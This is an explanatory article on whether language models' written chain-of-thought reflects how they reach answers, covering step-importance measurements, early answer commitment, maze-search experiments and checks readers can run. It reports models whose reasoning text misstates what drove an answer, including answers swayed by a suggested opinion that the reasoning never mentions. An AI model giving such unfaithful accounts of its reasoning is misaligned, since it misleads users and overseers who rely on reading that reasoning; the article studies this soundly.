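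*The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) reports that if the altered reasoning still ends with a line such as "The answer is 864", small and medium-sized models tend to repeat that answer regardless of the steps above it. An experimenter who leaves the line in place may wrongly conclude that the steps don't affect the answer.

### Can a reader tell which steps matter?

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured importance without adding any errors. They stopped a model after each step, let it finish 50 times, and counted how often it reached its original answer. The importance of a step is

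chance of the same answer after the step − chance of the same answer before it.

In one geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup, but writing this changed nothing. Later it wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A, and the chance of reaching its final answer rose from about 52% to 94%, giving this step an importance of 0.42. Both sentences read like a person checking their work. Other language models asked to pick out the important steps did better than a simple baseline but far below the best score the measurements allowed.

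Du and colleagues also found that a small Qwen3 model with its reasoning mode on was already likely to reach the right answer at the first step in 61% of its responses, compared with 24% with the mode off. They infer that the model had effectively solved these problems before it began to write. But their measure lets the model continue reasoning after the first step, so the model may still have needed the written steps to solve them. Similarly, a person who always multiplies correctly on paper is likely to succeed even before they start, though they still need the paper to work out the answer.

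A better test is to interrupt the model's reasoning and make it answer at once. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) did this at different points with DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. They also trained small classifiers to predict the final answer from the models' internal activity. On questions that mostly require recall, both methods could often identify the answer near the start of the reasoning, long before the text gave any sign of it. On graduate-level science questions, DeepSeek-R1's text and its internal answer developed together. GPT-OSS showed a larger gap between the two on these questions, but a smaller one than on the recall questions.

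Stopping the reasoning once the classifier was confident cut token use by up to 80% on the easier questions and 30% on the harder ones, with similar accuracy. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, likewise shortened reasoning by up to 55% with almost no loss. So the later parts of a chain-of-thought often come after the model has settled on an answer, even when they are worded as if the question were still open.

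### Right answers after meaningless steps

It is hard to say whether pages of ordinary prose are valid reasoning. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, therefore trained small models from scratch to find paths through mazes, using a kind of reasoning that a program can check. The text records a search method called A*, which repeatedly explores the cell with the lowest value of

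f = g + h,

where g is the number of steps from the start and h is the distance to the goal, counted in rows and columns. If the start is at (1, 3) and the goal at (2, 5), the search begins with g = 0 and h = 1 + 2 = 3.

Valmeekam and colleagues trained a model only on mazes and their solutions, and it found a valid path in 10.0% of new mazes. A model that also learned from correct search records found one in 79.9%. A third model, trained with each maze paired with the search record of a different maze, found one in 83.3%, although none of the reasoning it wrote before a right answer was valid.

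This shows that text can improve answers without meaning what it appears to mean. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that a consistent pattern in the training text helps, since accuracy dipped when they mixed correct and swapped records. The finding is weaker evidence about large models, which learn from human writing in which the steps usually bear on the problem. Even in the mazes, 97.7% of the right answers from the model trained on correct records followed a valid search. That share fell to about half in a separate test on mazes needing longer searches than any in training.

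### The dispute over the word "thought"

The maze experiments are central to a paper presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*. They accept that the text makes models more accurate. Their objection is that words like "thought" lead people to judge an answer by how sensible the text before it sounds. They propose to treat the text as something the model has learned to add to the prompt. If T is the task and A the added text, then A is useful when

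P(correct answer | T + A) > P(correct answer | T),

and nothing in this condition requires A to make sense to a person.

Kambhampati and colleagues support the practical worry with an experiment on people who could not check a model's answers themselves. Seeing the reasoning, or a summary of it, made these people more likely to accept an answer, whether or not it was right. They also warn against treating long reasoning as a sign of effort. The length of one maze-solving model's reasoning had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the length of the search on mazes like those in its training, but only 0.02 on a different kind of maze. Correlations between human response times and the length of a model's reasoning might likewise depend on the material being familiar to the model.

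Other researchers think the text is more informative. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that the model behind the company's unit distance proof reasons as a human would, and that anyone can read its chain-of-thought. But OpenAI released only a summary that two experts had rewritten with the help of another model, so readers cannot check his claim against the original. Dhoot and colleagues' results are better evidence, because they show that when a model uses a hint that takes work to decode, the text usually reveals it.

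The two sides disagree most directly about whether a model's "aha" or "wait" can mark a sudden realisation. Kambhampati and colleagues say it cannot, because the model has no internal state that could change in that way. Boppana and colleagues found these words almost only in responses where the answer they could read from the model's internal activity changed greatly. This finding makes Kambhampati and colleagues' claim too strong, although the words did not reliably appear at the moment of the change.

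Much of the remaining disagreement comes from the choice of task. When a model cannot multiply two large numbers directly, it uses the partial products it writes down, and changing one tends to change the answer. The text before an answer may have very little effect when the model can recall the fact at once. Calling the text "thought" hides this difference. It also suggests a likeness to people that none of these experiments tested, since a written partial product can be essential to a model whose memory works nothing like a person's.

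### Checks that a reader can run

The simplest check is to ask the same question again and allow only a short answer. The length limit matters because models often reason even when told not to. This check works best on a set of similar questions with known answers. If direct answers are just as accurate, the model did not need the reasoning, and if they are more accurate, as on the letter strings, it is better to leave the reasoning out. If the question contained an opinion or a suggested answer, another check is to remove it and ask again. A changed answer suggests that the opinion or suggestion influenced the model, whether or not the written reasoning mentions it.

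A person can test a particular step by changing it and letting the model continue from there. In the reasoning for 24 × 36, they could replace the partial product 144 with 154 and delete everything after it. If the model then answers 874, it used the altered number. If it answers 864, it found the right total some other way. Models vary from run to run, so one attempt is not enough. If 18 of 20 runs give 864 with the original text and 9 of 20 do so with the altered text, the difference is 45 percentage points, give or take about 25. The test requires a system that lets the user edit the model's own text. Pasting the altered reasoning into a new message is a weaker test, because the model may start again from the question.

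A reader should also check that the answer follows from the reasoning. The Decoder's *Yet another study doubts that LLM reasoning shows true logic* describes a Google Gemini model that correctly worked out that 1776 was a leap year, then concluded that it was a normal year. When The Decoder tried the question on other models, GPT-5-Thinking and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered it correctly, but Gemini 2.5 Flash got the leap year calculation wrong.

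The most useful check, where the task allows it, is to redo the work. If an apartment's running total is 5 and the next score is −5, the new total should be 0. A model that writes 10 has added 5 instead of −5, and a reader can correct the error without knowing how the model works. A spreadsheet can add up the scores from all 320 statements and show which apartment has the highest total, even if the model's reasons for choosing another sound convincing.
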